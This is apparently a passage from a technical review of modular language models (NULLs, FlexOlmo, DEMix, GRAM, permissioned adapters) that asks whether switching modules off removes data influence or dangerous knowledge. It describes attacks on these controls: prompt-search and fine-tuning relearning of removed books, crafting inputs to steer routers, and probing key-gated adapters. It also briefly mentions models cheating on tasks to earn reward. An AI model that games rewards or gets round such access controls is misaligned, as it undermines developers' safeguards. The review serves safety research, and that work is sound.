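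If a module can be switched off, an investigator can estimate how much its training data influenced an answer without retraining the model. The investigator computes the probability of the answer with the module on, then again with it off. The difference estimates the data's influence, provided that the model with the module off behaves like one that never trained on that data.

FlexOlmo meets this condition exactly unless the developer retrains the merged router, an optional step. The shared parts stay frozen, so deleting an owner's expert and router row leaves the same parameters that the developer would have assembled without that owner.

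Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) show in *Memorization Sinks* that the condition is harder to meet when modules train together. They trained a model in which repeated texts could change only certain neurons and all other texts could change only the rest. Removing the first group still harmed the model's general performance, because the other neurons had adapted to its presence. They also prove, for a simplified network, that removing a neuron doesn't produce the same model as training without that neuron's data. Switching off a module might therefore change an output by damaging the model, even if the module's data had nothing to do with that output.

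### NULLs: a switch for each of six million articles

FlexOlmo can only switch everything an owner contributed on or off together, and giving each document its own expert would take far too many resources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces models called NULLs, which avoid both problems by letting sources share neurons in different combinations.

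In each feedforward layer, a NULL has a shared backbone of 500 neurons that run on every text, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each source uses 100 of the sinks. The source's identifier, such as the title of a Wikipedia article, is the seed for a random number generator that picks them, so the same title always gives the same 100. If a(x) is the list of neuron activities for a token and m(s) is the mask for source s, the layer computes

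y = W (m(s) ⊙ a(x))

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and W is the layer's output matrix. The mask has a 1 for each backbone neuron and each of the source's sinks, and a 0 for every other sink. A token therefore uses 600 of the layer's 8,500 neurons.

A second source picks each of the first source's 100 sinks with a probability of 100/8,000, so two sources share

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

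sinks on average. Sources overlap very little in pairs, but no sink belongs to one source. With 6 million articles, each sink serves about 75,000 of them.

#### Why facts settle in the sinks

Differences in how often neurons change separate out the facts specific to a source, without the developers labeling them. Suppose only one article gives the birthplace of an obscure chemist. Each time the article comes up in training, both the backbone and the article's sinks adjust to predict the birthplace better. The backbone then adjusts to all the other articles, which tends to overwrite what it learned. The article's sinks run on only one in 80 of the other articles, so they keep much more of what they learned.

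Over repeated passes, the sinks learn to predict the birthplace well. The loss on that fact is then small, so the backbone learns little more about it, and training on other text erodes what it had already learned. If a fact appears in many articles, however, those articles use different sinks but the same backbone, so the backbone is trained on the fact repeatedly.

Earlier experiments with memorization sinks support this account, though the separation was incomplete. Models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on a mixture that included repeated children's stories. A standard model predicted the repeated stories much better than new ones, and removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap. The method also needs consistent identifiers. In a smaller test, it still worked when the identifiers were wrong about 10% of the time, but it worked much less well at 50%.

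### Removing a Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a NULL with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. They used GPT-5 to turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers, and scored the model by its truth ratio:

truth ratio = p(correct answer) / average p(wrong answer)

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length, so that long answers don't score worse just for having more tokens. If the adjusted probability is 0.30 for the correct answer and averages 0.10 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 3. The model counts as knowing the fact if the ratio is above 1.

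Removing an article meant replacing its sinks with those of the most similar other article. Facts that appeared in several articles kept nearly the same truth ratios. For most facts found in only one article, the ratios fell to near zero, but some of these facts remained. A model retrained without the article could also answer questions about the remaining facts, presumably by inferring them from related knowledge. On average, the model with replaced sinks matched the retrained model on the facts that retraining removed, the facts that the retrained model could still infer, and the shared facts. Two methods that instead changed the weights of a finished model damaged shared facts about as quickly as they removed facts found only in the target article.

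The number of sinks per source affects how much the model can learn. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average truth ratio for article-specific facts rose from about 1 with 50 sinks per source to 5.8 with 250. Increasing the overlap between sources caused slightly more of their knowledge to leak into the backbone.

NULLs don't seem to lose general ability. They averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model. This is weak evidence, because both models were close to guessing on one of the four, a two-choice test on which they scored 53% and 51%.

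### Removing the Harry Potter books

To test a larger source, Ghosal and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter NULL on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more source. With the books' sinks off, the model did about as well as a model not trained on the books, both at predicting their text and at answering 200 questions about them. Given the first words of the series, it wrote about Hogwarts with the sinks on and about a city council with them off.

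The removal also withstood two attacks. In the first, an algorithm searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce the books, and it did no better than on the model that had never seen them. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the books and tested it on the rest. The NULL relearned the books at about the same rate as the model that had never seen them. When the researchers instead removed the books by changing a model's weights after training, ten steps of fine-tuning undid the removal.

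These attacks targeted the model with the books' sinks switched off, but the sinks' neurons were still in the weights. Anyone with the weights and the identifier could regenerate the mask and turn them back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting a source's neurons to zero for permanent removal, but their experiments only switch the neurons off. Zeroing would also affect other sources. Each removal would erase 1/80 of the remaining pool, so 55 removals would erase about half of the pool ((79/80)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.50) and about half of every other article's sinks.

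### From removal to attribution

If switching off an article's sinks is equivalent to retraining without the article, the resulting change in an answer's probability measures the article's influence on that answer. Ghosal and colleagues propose this use but leave open whether it is reliable. Their comparisons with retraining are averages over groups of facts, while attribution must be accurate for individual outputs. Switching off the sinks could overestimate an article's influence on half the answers and underestimate it on the rest, and the averages could still match.

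The comparison also depends on what replaces the article. The test activates the sinks of the most similar article instead, so it measures the original article's influence relative to that one. This is reasonable because a model without the original would probably rely on the similar article too, but a different method for choosing the similar article could change the result.

Developers also have to define the sources before training. An investigator can't test a single paragraph if each source is an article, or switch one author's work on or off separately if each source is a publisher. It is not yet known whether the separation would survive post-training or hold in models with many more than 1 billion parameters.

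Finally, the model needs the right mask when it runs. For ordinary use, Ghosal and colleagues suggest comparing the prompt with a summary vector for each source and using the closest source's mask. The warfarin question might draw on one article about warfarin and another about ibuprofen, but the model would run the sinks of only one. Switching off the other article's sinks would change nothing because they were already off, so the test would measure that article's influence as zero, however much the backbone had learned from it.

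### Why an active module is not proof

A match between an output and a dataset can be misleading, as a test by Shi and colleagues shows. They tested whether someone could extract an owner's private documents from FlexOlmo. They took 10,000 documents from its mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and had it write 256 more, ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

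| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Mathematics expert alone | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The public model reproduced about ten documents it had never seen, apparently because their openings allowed only one natural continuation. FlexOlmo, with the mathematics expert available, reproduced about 70 documents from that expert's training data. If those 70 include the same ten, about one in seven of the matches would have occurred without the mathematics data.

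These rates are low, and they probably overstate the risk for the other datasets, because the mathematics data was the smallest and its expert trained on it three times. But the attack may miss some of what a model has memorized, since it extracted only 60% of the documents from a model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained on a small dataset.

A log of FlexOlmo's active experts would not show which data owner was responsible for an output. FlexOlmo runs four experts on every token, and at most one of them is the public expert, so at least three private experts are always active, whatever the text is about. If being active were enough to establish responsibility, at least three owners could claim credit for every token.

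Running an expert often has little effect on the output. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compared routing records with ablation in three standard MoEs. Among the experts active on a token, they measured the damage from removing the one that scored highest on a measure such as how often it runs, and separately from removing the one that scored lowest. None of their four measures reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. In the early and middle layers they tested in OLMoE, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts cut the probability of the correct next token by only about 8% on average. Modules trained on separate domains may be less interchangeable, but establishing that would also require ablation.

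Even when a module is inactive, the data it was trained on may still influence the output. DEMix's attention layers are shared across domains, so what they learned from medical papers could affect an answer to a legal question while the medical expert is off. Switching experts on or off would not reveal this influence.

Influence functions can examine those shared parts, work on models without modules and rank individual documents. A switch could narrow their search to one module's data. For example, DEMix's medical expert was trained on slightly fewer papers than the 3.8 million examples that Li and colleagues searched with LoRIF, although research papers are usually much longer than fine-tuning examples.

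## Does switching a component off remove what it knows?

A medical module contributes nothing to an answer while it is off, but the rest of the model may still contain some medical knowledge. Researchers measure how much by comparing this remainder with a model trained on data filtered to remove medical text.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is an example of filtering. Researchers used trained classifiers and rule-based filters to find documents related to biological threats, then trained a model on the rest. They also checked the model's general knowledge, because a model that is bad at everything would do badly on biology too.

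### Removing experts from DEMix and FlexOlmo

Gururangan and colleagues made this comparison for each of DEMix's eight domains, using their smallest model (125 million parameters per token). They measured perplexity on each domain with every expert available, with that domain's expert disabled, and after retraining the model with a collection of old books in place of that domain. The last column divides the damage from disabling the expert by the damage from never training on the domain.

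| Domain | All experts | Expert disabled | Never trained on it | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
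| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

Removal was least complete for medicine. Removing the medical expert left about a third of what the model had gained from medical papers, presumably in the attention layers and embeddings that all domains share. Gururangan and colleagues warn that because of these shared parts, removing an expert "offers no guarantee of having fully forgotten content".

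On news and web pages, the model without the expert did worse than one retrained without data from that domain. Gururangan and colleagues take this as a sign that most domain-specific learning happens in the experts. It may also mean that the remaining parts had come to depend on the missing expert, or that the old books helped the retrained model with ordinary prose. These two domains bring the overall average closer to the retrained models' average. Across the other six, perplexity averaged 29.0 with the expert disabled and 32.5 in the retrained models.

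FlexOlmo avoids leakage into the shared parts by freezing them while owners train on private data. When Shi and colleagues removed its news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. But removing all influence of a dataset doesn't necessarily remove the ability it supported. In the news test, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another model grades the result out of 100. The full FlexOlmo scored 80.7. The public model scored 76.0, even though the developers had used a classifier to remove news articles from its training data. A newspaper could therefore withdraw its archive from FlexOlmo completely, but the remaining model could still write news.

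### How GRAM trains removable modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) lets the shared parts learn something from every domain but limits how much. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and Roland and colleagues published it in July 2026. Every feedforward layer has a large core block and one small module for each restricted domain. The layer adds the outputs of any active modules to the core block's output.

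The method depends on separating two things that ordinary training does together. A part of the network can help to make a prediction without learning from the result, because developers can block the update to its parameters. Each batch of training text comes from one dataset, and the batch's label determines which parts run and which parts learn:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
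| General text | The core, sometimes with one random module | Everything that ran |
| Virology papers | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |

Here the core includes the attention layers and embeddings as well as the core feedforward blocks. Three settings control the procedure:

- Auxiliary spread, p_as, is the probability that the core learns from a batch of restricted text. A higher value improves the shared parts but leaves more of the domain in them.
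- Core robustness, p_cr, is the probability that a random module joins in on general text. Without this, the core would never learn to work with the modules on general text.
- Auxiliary factor, p_af, sets how often training draws on each restricted dataset. A value of 3 means three times as often as its share of the data.

In the main experiment, every virology batch trained the virology module, and about half also trained the core (p_as = 0.5). Every general batch trained the core, and about 20% also trained one of the four modules (p_cr = 0.2), or about 5% for each module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the core is frozen whenever the model learns from restricted text. In this experiment, the core was frozen for only about half of the virology batches.

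### Measuring removal by compute

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a domain by its compute ratio. They first train an ordinary dense model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each domain about 100 times during training. They fit a curve to these losses,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. The curve then gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any particular loss:

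s = (A / loss)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is the number of steps the baseline needed to match the tested model's loss, divided by the number the baseline needed to reach its own final loss.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss after s steps is L(s) = 8s^(−0.1), which gives a final loss of 3.18. A model with a loss of 3.41 when its virology module is off matches the baseline at about 5,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 4.01 would give a ratio of 0.1. A model that predicts virology better than the finished baseline has a ratio above 1.

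A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone, because half the compute produces much more than half the improvement in loss. Loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. In this example, the baseline's loss reaches 4.01 within 1,000 steps, and the remaining 9,000 steps lower it by only 0.83.

### A first test on children's stories

The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics (deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions) their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. They also trained five models on filtered stories, one without any of the four topics and four with just one topic each from the four.

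With all its modules off, GRAM closely matched the filtered model. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM's compute ratios were 0.61 for deadlines, 0.69 for aliens, 0.90 for bygone eras and 0.85 for cultural traditions. The filtered model, which had never seen these topics, scored 0.64, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.84. In one sample story, a boy hears a strange whirring before dawn. GRAM continued the story with an alien when the alien module was on and with tiny robots in the fields when that module was off. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

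The score of 0.90 for bygone eras shows that even filtering can remove very little. By training on stories about the other topics, the model learned almost everything it needed to predict stories about the past.

DEMix did much worse in the same test, scoring 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues blame the lack of a shared core, because each expert had to learn basic language from its own small dataset. Since DEMix scored low on everything, its low score on removed topics (0.26) isn't evidence that the removal worked.

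This small model also shows why core robustness (p_cr) needs a moderate value. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but 0.87 with one on. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the core depended so heavily on an active module that its score without one fell to 0.79.

Adding topics caused no sudden failure. As the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, general performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on kept topics at about 0.9. Performance on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly with more modules.

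### Four restricted domains at 800 million parameters

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text, made up of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. Each supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers went through the same processing as the restricted ones, so that a model couldn't score better on virology just by learning how papers look.

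Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives:

- For data filtering, they trained five separate models, one for each capability profile. One learned only the general data, and each of the others also learned one restricted domain.
- For low-rank adapters, they trained a single model on general data, froze it, and trained a small removable addition for each domain. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W.
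- For post-hoc unlearning, they took the finished baseline and used a method called MaxEnt to make its predictions on the unwanted domains as uncertain as possible.

The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five profiles. The last column gives the ratios for removed domains after the researchers fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed text to see whether the capability would return.

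| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Post-hoc unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Post-hoc unlearning suppressed knowledge of the domains it targeted without removing it, since fine-tuning restored most of the capability. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned models scored even lower on those domains than models that had never trained on them, so a test run only at that point would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which introduces a related training method called SGTM, also describes filtering as more robust to fine-tuning than post-hoc unlearning.

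GRAM resisted fine-tuning far better, though not quite as well as the filtered models. Its score on removed domains rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the filtered models. GRAM's score probably rose more because its core had learned from half the restricted batches.

GRAM's lead over filtering on kept domains probably overstates its quality. Training sampled the restricted datasets at three or four times their share of the data, and GRAM could learn from all four domains, while a filtered model had at most one.

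#### The average hides large differences

With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on virology, 0.76 on cybersecurity, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.07 on Lisp. Removal was nearly complete for Lisp but weak for cybersecurity. If scores on removed domains barely change between profiles, we can infer from the overall average that virology would score about 0.7 with its module off.

Most of the knowledge that remains after a component is switched off seems to come from the general data rather than from faulty routing. The adapter model's base had never trained on any of the four domains, yet with only the virology adapter on, the model still scored 0.72 on cybersecurity and 0.60 on nuclear physics, just below GRAM. Researchers similarly found that in ordinary dense models, languages and code were easier to separate than academic subjects written in the same English.

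Roland and colleagues assigned labels by dataset, and the only thing they describe removing from the general data is Lisp. Ordinary web pages about viruses or computer security therefore presumably stayed in the training data for both GRAM and the filtered models. Although the filtered models were not trained on the virology papers, they were probably trained on other text about virology.

Some evidence suggests that switching a module off mainly affects the terms specific to its domain. Roland and colleagues took one sentence from each of three restricted domains and measured how much harder each token became to predict with the module off. The increase was concentrated on terms such as "viral" and "fission", while ordinary words barely changed. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so the results don't show how often removal is this selective.

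A module can also be partly switched on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, performance on the module's domain rose smoothly from its level with the module removed to about the baseline's level, with no effect on general text.

#### Adapters did about as well

Low-rank adapters matched GRAM on most measures, which weakens the case for GRAM's more complicated training. Adapters also offer a simpler guarantee, because the base model never sees restricted text and deleting every adapter leaves exactly the model that training on filtered data produces. With GRAM, researchers have to test how much restricted knowledge stayed in the core.

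Roland and colleagues think their experiment favoured adapters, because it used little restricted data and made only one pass over the full dataset. Adapters may lack the capacity to learn a large domain. In a smaller experiment, on a model with 100 million parameters, they trained adapters by GRAM's method and feedforward modules by the adapters' method. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module. GRAM did better than adapters when several modules were on together and when half the training labels were missing.

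Both methods improve on filtering mainly by using less compute. Filtering needed five training runs for the five profiles, while GRAM needed one and added at most 10% to the feedforward parameters active at any one time.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three domains. These are average compute ratios for the removed domains at five of the sizes, before and after fine-tuning:

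| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Adapters | Filtering, fine-tuned | GRAM, fine-tuned | Adapters, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

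GRAM stays close to filtering throughout, and removal seems to improve with model size under all three methods. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger baseline also learns details found only in the domain's documents, so a model trained without them falls further behind.

The improvement after fine-tuning is partly due to the test's design. The fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so the sample became much smaller relative to the training data. Lisp also lowers the averages. At 800 million parameters, cybersecurity and nuclear physics alone average 0.71, and the combined average can't show whether those two domains improved with model size as much as Lisp did. The 2- and 5-billion-parameter results each come from a single run.

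Roland and colleagues caution that the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. The 5-billion-parameter baseline needed 42% of its training to match GRAM on those domains. By then it had used roughly 16 times as much compute as the entire 800-million-parameter run (0.42 × 5 × 99.4 / (0.8 × 16.1) ≈ 16). The large model with its modules off therefore probably predicts these domains better than the smaller model with all its modules on. This matters for safety because, if a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a large enough model might pass that level even with the module removed.

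#### The odd result at 5 billion

GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters is an outlier in the scaling test. With the module on, GRAM scored 1.51, compared with 1.01 for the filtered model and 1.02 for GRAM at 2 billion parameters. Taken at face value, the score means GRAM learned as much virology as the baseline would have learned from 50% more training.

Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they processed batches. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so developers split it into pieces and add up the updates. In GRAM's smaller runs, every piece followed the same routing rule, which seems to have weakened the modules' training. To compensate, the researchers showed the model restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they let pieces follow different rules and kept their updates separate, which fixed the weakness, but they left the extra repetition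 in place.

A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without extra repetition, the new procedure raised GRAM's score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on removed domains barely changed (0.70 to 0.69). The researchers did not rerun the 5-billion-parameter model with a lower setting. They now believe GRAM would match filtering without the repetition, so the 1.51 should not count as a benefit of scale.

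### What ablation leaves in the model

#### Knowledge in the shared parts

The children's stories give the clearest measurement of leakage. Roland and colleagues varied p_as, the probability that the core learns from restricted text, while holding core robustness at 0.5:

| Compute ratio | Core never learns from restricted text | Core always learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
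| Kept topics | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removed topics | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from all the data (p_as = 1) improves the model in every respect except removal. At this setting, a little fine-tuning restored performance on the removed topics almost to the baseline, even though their modules were gone. Developers therefore have to balance a better shared model against cleaner removal, and Roland and colleagues recommend setting p_as between 0.3 and 0.5. NULLs, by contrast, always train the shared backbone on every source.

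#### Facts the model can work out

A model without a medical module might still answer the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. It could learn from general biology texts that warfarin slows clotting and from a news story that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, then combine the two facts to produce the warning. Filtering has the same limitation, since neither text is labelled as medical.

Models can also learn from stray text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes learned things that seemed to be missing from their training data, such as basic French. Unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise acceptable documents, so filtering whole documents either leaves some of these passages in or removes a lot of useful text.

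Some capabilities may be impossible to separate. Roland and colleagues give the example of biology and virology, which may be so closely related that removing one always damages the other. Better routing wouldn't help in that case, because even a perfectly filtered model would lose some biology.

#### Information in the prompt

Ablation removes what a model learned in training, but the model can still use text in its context. If a user pastes in the leaflet for warfarin, a model with no medical module can find the line about ibuprofen and repeat it. A model that can search the web might fetch the leaflet itself.

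When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues announced GRAM on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could learn continually or derive what was missing. Someone replied that it would, because supplying a whole field of knowledge in the prompt takes a lot of text and compute, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for it. This argument is reasonable for such a company, but much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody monitors the prompts. It also works better for fields that take a textbook to learn than for a single fact that fits in a short prompt.

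### Going further than filtering

Matching a filtered model may not be enough. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text with the most medical documents removed. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the models to make them worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and measured how much text each needed to match an unfiltered model.

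At 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model after training multiplied the amount needed by only 1.5, which suggests that suppression works better during training than afterwards. The suppressed model's advantage over filtering alone grew with size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to about 20 times at 1 billion.

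The method has drawbacks. Compared with filtering alone, suppression made the 1-billion-parameter model somewhat worse at biology questions. On medical questions, its advantage over a model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. It also produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities, so a hospital couldn't switch medical knowledge back on. Nobody seems to have tried combining it with removable modules.

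### After pretraining

All of GRAM's results come from models that had only been trained to predict text. People mostly use models that have also been post-trained, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation between modules would survive that stage. It might not, because BAR's developers had to unfreeze their model's shared parts during post-training. If GRAM's core learned from medical conversations at that stage, it would keep some medical knowledge even with the medical module off.

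The tests also measured prediction loss, which usually tracks performance on real tasks but can fail to reflect a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer can't tell from a virology score of 0.7 whether the model could help someone carry out a dangerous experiment.

No published work appears to have tested GRAM's domain modules after post-training or beyond 5 billion parameters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied similar routing during post-training, but they used it to stop models cheating on tasks to earn reward, not to remove knowledge of a domain. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

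## Who decides which components may run?

Choosing modules for a request requires deciding which modules suit the text and which ones the user may use. A single selector often merges these decisions. A hospital assistant might have modules for drug guidance, patient records, billing and personnel files. A nurse who asks about ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin needs drug guidance and patient records. If the nurse asks about a colleague's suspension, the personnel module is the most relevant, and only a permission rule keeps it off.

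A mistake about relevance usually makes the answer worse, while a mistake about permission gives someone information they shouldn't have. Relevance also depends on the text, which the user writes. Someone who can make a request look medical can get a learned router such as EMO's to run the experts it favours for medical text. A security rule therefore has to rely on something the user can't edit, such as the credentials attached to an account. The two decisions combine as

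modules that run = permitted modules ∩ relevant modules

where ∩ means that a module must be in both sets. The relevance selector can then leave out a permitted module, but it can never add a forbidden one.

Roland and colleagues connect permission to least privilege, a long-established security principle that people and programs should have only the access their task requires. Permission limits the nurse's access to what the job requires, and relevance can reduce it further, for instance by leaving the patient-records component off when the nurse asks about billing codes.

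Some designs put the permission in the input. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a secret token acts as a key, and the router turns on the private-data adapter only when the key is valid. Nothing else in the prompt can change the routing. But only the router enforces this rule, and nobody has yet studied whether an attacker could get past it by systematically searching for inputs that turn on the adapter or by inferring the key from the model's behaviour.

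### Information flow control

In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of permission into a formal rule for knowledge stored in a model's parameters. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. They divide the training data into security domains, such as the files of one project, and train one module for each.

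1. Developers start with a model trained on public text and freeze it.
2. They train a small adapter for each security domain, using only that domain's documents.
3. When a request arrives, the system removes every module that the user's access policy excludes.
4. It ranks the remaining modules by how closely their domains match the request and keeps the best few, three by default.
5. It runs those modules and averages their predictions, giving more weight to modules that have predicted the text well so far.

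The system has to apply the policy before it ranks the modules. Suppose it runs the two highest-ranked modules, and the nurse's question matches personnel files, which the policy forbids, at 0.8, patient records at 0.6 and drug guidance at 0.5. If the system applies the policy first, patient records and drug guidance run. If it ranked first and removed forbidden modules afterwards, only patient records would run. The answer would then depend on what the personnel files contain, even though their module never ran, and the nurse could try different questions to learn which topics the files cover.

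A router trained on all the data can leak in the same way, even if it can choose only permitted modules, because forbidden documents may have influenced how it ranks those modules. Tiwari and colleagues therefore use BERT, an existing language model, to turn the request and each domain's text into vectors, and they compare the request only with permitted domains. They also give a small bonus to domains with more training data, but calculate each domain's share of the data from permitted data alone.

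Their guarantee is called non-interference. Let D and D′ be two versions of the training data that agree on every domain in the user's policy a. For every request x,

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

where M is the model's probability distribution over outputs. If someone replaced all the personnel files with blank pages and retrained the personnel module, the nurse would get every possible answer with exactly the same probability as before.

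One of the paper's faster selectors seems not to meet this definition. It groups similar domains in advance, using text from all of them, and then searches only the group nearest to the request. The system recalculates each group's centre from permitted domains, but forbidden documents can still affect which permitted domains share a group, and so which modules run. The slower selector avoids this problem by comparing the request with each permitted domain separately.

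The guarantee also assumes that someone has sorted the documents correctly, that the base model learned only from public text, and that users can't change their own policies. It doesn't protect a fact that also appears in a permitted domain.

#### What the guarantee costs

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit communities as security domains. They tried 500 random access policies and measured how far perplexity fell below that of the public model. It fell by 11.5% on average with one permitted community, and by about 38% with all 50. An insecure model fine-tuned on all the data together reduced it by 48%. On code from 79 repositories, the secure design reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for the insecure model.

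The system took at most 1.9% longer to respond than the ordinary model and used up to 13% more memory on each processor. Those figures come from running the three modules on three processors at once, so total memory use was about 3.4 times as high (3 × 1.13). Merging the modules into one before running them avoids the extra memory use but lowers the best reduction in perplexity from 38% to 29%.

They also tested withholding the community that a text came from while permitting many others, and the improvement was only slightly smaller. This helps users who lack access to the ideal module. But as in FlexOlmo's news test, blocking a domain's documents did not remove the ability those documents supported, so a company that wants to withhold a skill has to measure that skill separately.

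Adapters on a frozen public model can satisfy non-interference, but GRAM doesn't, because its core learns from some of the restricted text. A hospital would have good reason to prefer the adapters, since a single sentence leaked from its patient records could do harm.

### Permission-aware language models

A simpler approach is to train a separate model for each access level, but *DOMBA* (2024) reports that this can make the models much less useful because each has little training data. *AdapterSwap* (2024) keeps one base model and picks the best adapter among those a user may access. On restricted web text, a version built on Llama-2 had a perplexity of 2.4 with the matching adapter available and 15.2 without it.

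Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, developed a general way to define and audit such systems. A program outside the model checks the user's credentials, converts them into a list of permitted domains and attaches the list to every query. Users can't see or edit the list. Access control is correct if every response uses only the parameters trained on permitted domains, plus any parameters not tied to a domain. They call such a response "relevant" rather than "permitted", the term used here. They also tested enforcing access through instructions in the prompt, and found it ineffective.

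To check that a system works as designed, an auditor sends the same question twice, once with credentials for its domain and once with credentials for unrelated domains. Jayaraman and colleagues score the difference in two ways:

- The Utility Gap Index is the difference in answer quality, such as accuracy, between the two sets of credentials.
- The Domain Distinguishability Index measures how well an auditor can tell the active domain's training documents from another domain's by how the model responds to them. One version gives the probability that a random document from the active domain looks more familiar to the model than a random document from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

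They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets, with an adapter for each domain. On the larger model, one standard test of familiarity gave distinguishability scores of 0.98 to 1.00 on four datasets and 0.90 on the fifth. The accuracy gap was up to about 0.50 on short factual questions. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the utility gap was close to zero. An algorithm had created its "domains" by clustering one pool of similar questions, so a neighbouring domain's adapter worked as well.

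Neither score measures how much forbidden knowledge remains. Jayaraman and colleagues consider an accuracy gap above 0.2 enough to infer that access control is working. Suppose a model answers 90% of a domain's questions correctly with permission and 60% without it. The gap is 0.3, so the model passes. But if a model never trained on that domain would answer 40% correctly, the restricted user still benefits from the forbidden data on 20% of the questions. Jayaraman and colleagues train their adapters separately, which rules out this kind of leak, so their scores only need to detect faulty implementations. For a model with a shared core like GRAM's, an auditor would also need a comparison with a model trained on data that excludes the domain.

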